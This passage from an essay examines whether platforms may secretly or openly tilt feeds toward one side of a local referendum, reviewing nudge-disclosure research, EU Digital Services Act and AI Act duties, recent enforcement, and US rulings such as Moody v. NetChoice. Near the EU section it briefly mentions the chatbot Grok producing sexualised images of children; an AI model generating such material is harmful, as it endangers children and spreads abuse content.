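Letting users choose their ranker would spread power among many rankers, but most people keep the default, so whoever sets it would retain much of the influence. Some users would choose a ranker that shows only their own side. A popular outside ranker could also contain a hidden push.

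### Whether a declared push is still objectionable

If the platform labels its two added posts, it removes the secrecy that Susser and colleagues object to, and Ana can leave those posts out when she judges local opinion from her feed.

Labels work much less well when the platform pushes by moving posts down. It can't label a post that Ana never sees, so it would have to tell her how many posts against closure it had moved down and let her look at them. A vague statement that the feed "promotes healthy discussion" would not help her. Even with perfect labels, the owner would still have more influence than anyone else in town.

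Most experiments with other kinds of nudge suggest that people don't resist a push just because they know about it. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 estimates from 23 publications. Disclosed nudges affected behaviour somewhat more than hidden ones, while disclosure made no difference to other outcomes. A University of Pennsylvania review of 87 tests found that transparency helped in 38% of them and made no difference in 60%. Explaining how the nudge worked was the only kind of disclosure with a clear benefit.

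These results may not apply to political feeds. Bruns and colleagues note that 88% of the estimates concern defaults, such as a donation that goes ahead unless someone opts out, and that all but two studies took place online or in a laboratory. A person may accept a default because it saves effort or looks like a recommendation, but a label on a political post may make her realise that someone wants her vote. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) also challenges the methods behind the common conclusion that disclosure does not change a nudge's effect.

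A platform with a good aim has little reason to hide the push if it still works when disclosed. If disclosure stops it from working, the push depended on people not knowing about it, which makes it harder to defend.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) regulates how platforms rank posts but does not forbid them to favour one opinion. Article 27 requires a platform to state in its terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of its recommender and any options users have for changing them. The platform must list the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. An instruction to reserve a tenth of every feed for one side of a referendum would be hard to leave out of that list. But the platform could comply by adding a sentence to its terms, which few residents would read.

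Verfassungsblog (2023) outlines further duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to public debate and elections, taking account of their recommenders' design. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. That version would protect Ana from posts chosen to suit her personality, but not from two posts that the platform shows to everyone.

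Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if they meet certain conditions. The technique must be intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Two accurate posts in a feed of twenty would probably not meet these conditions, and it is unclear whether losing a referendum counts as significant harm. The Act separately classes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties are phased in later than the ban.

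Recent enforcement of the Digital Services Act has mostly concerned other harms. In February 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design, with a possible fine of up to 6% of global turnover (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). It issued similar findings against Meta in July (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*). In November, it issued further preliminary findings against TikTok about a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed keeps showing people more of what they have watched, including videos about sadness or body image (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). TikTok disputes both sets of findings against it.

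The closest case to a stance nudge is the Commission's investigation, opened in December 2024, into whether TikTok had properly managed risks to Romania's presidential election. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that regulators will cope with contested harms if they can't enforce the law in a clear case. Harm from a feed that favours one opinion would be far more contested than her example, the sexualised images of children that the chatbot Grok produced and users spread on X.

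### What the US Constitution protects

American law starts from the platform's own right to free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. Under the ruling, a state may not override those choices to advance "its own vision of ideological balance", a phrase quoted in FBT Gibbons' *Can States Control Your Social Media Scroll*.

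The Court discussed only Facebook's main feed and YouTube's homepage, as the digital-rights group EFF points out. It also left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", a phrase quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Online speech showdown*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in a separate opinion that a feed might lose protection if software gives users what it predicts they want without applying any human standard.

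Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Hogan Lovells reads it as protecting platforms' decisions to sort and rank posts in general. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) argues that it clearly covers ranking only when the ranking enforces a platform's content guidelines, so companies would have to prove that their other choices are expressive.

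On either reading, the law could protect a deliberate push more securely than an accidental tilt, because an owner who orders staff to promote closure is expressing a view, while a feed that favours one side because its posts attract more clicks may not reflect anyone's view. Morally, though, the deliberate push is usually worse.

In August 2024, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, so it allowed part of a lawsuit over a child's death to proceed. In September 2025, another appeals court declined to block most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors, partly because the industry had not shown that such feeds are generally expressive. A platform that claims its feed as speech may therefore be better protected from regulators but easier to sue over what it recommends.
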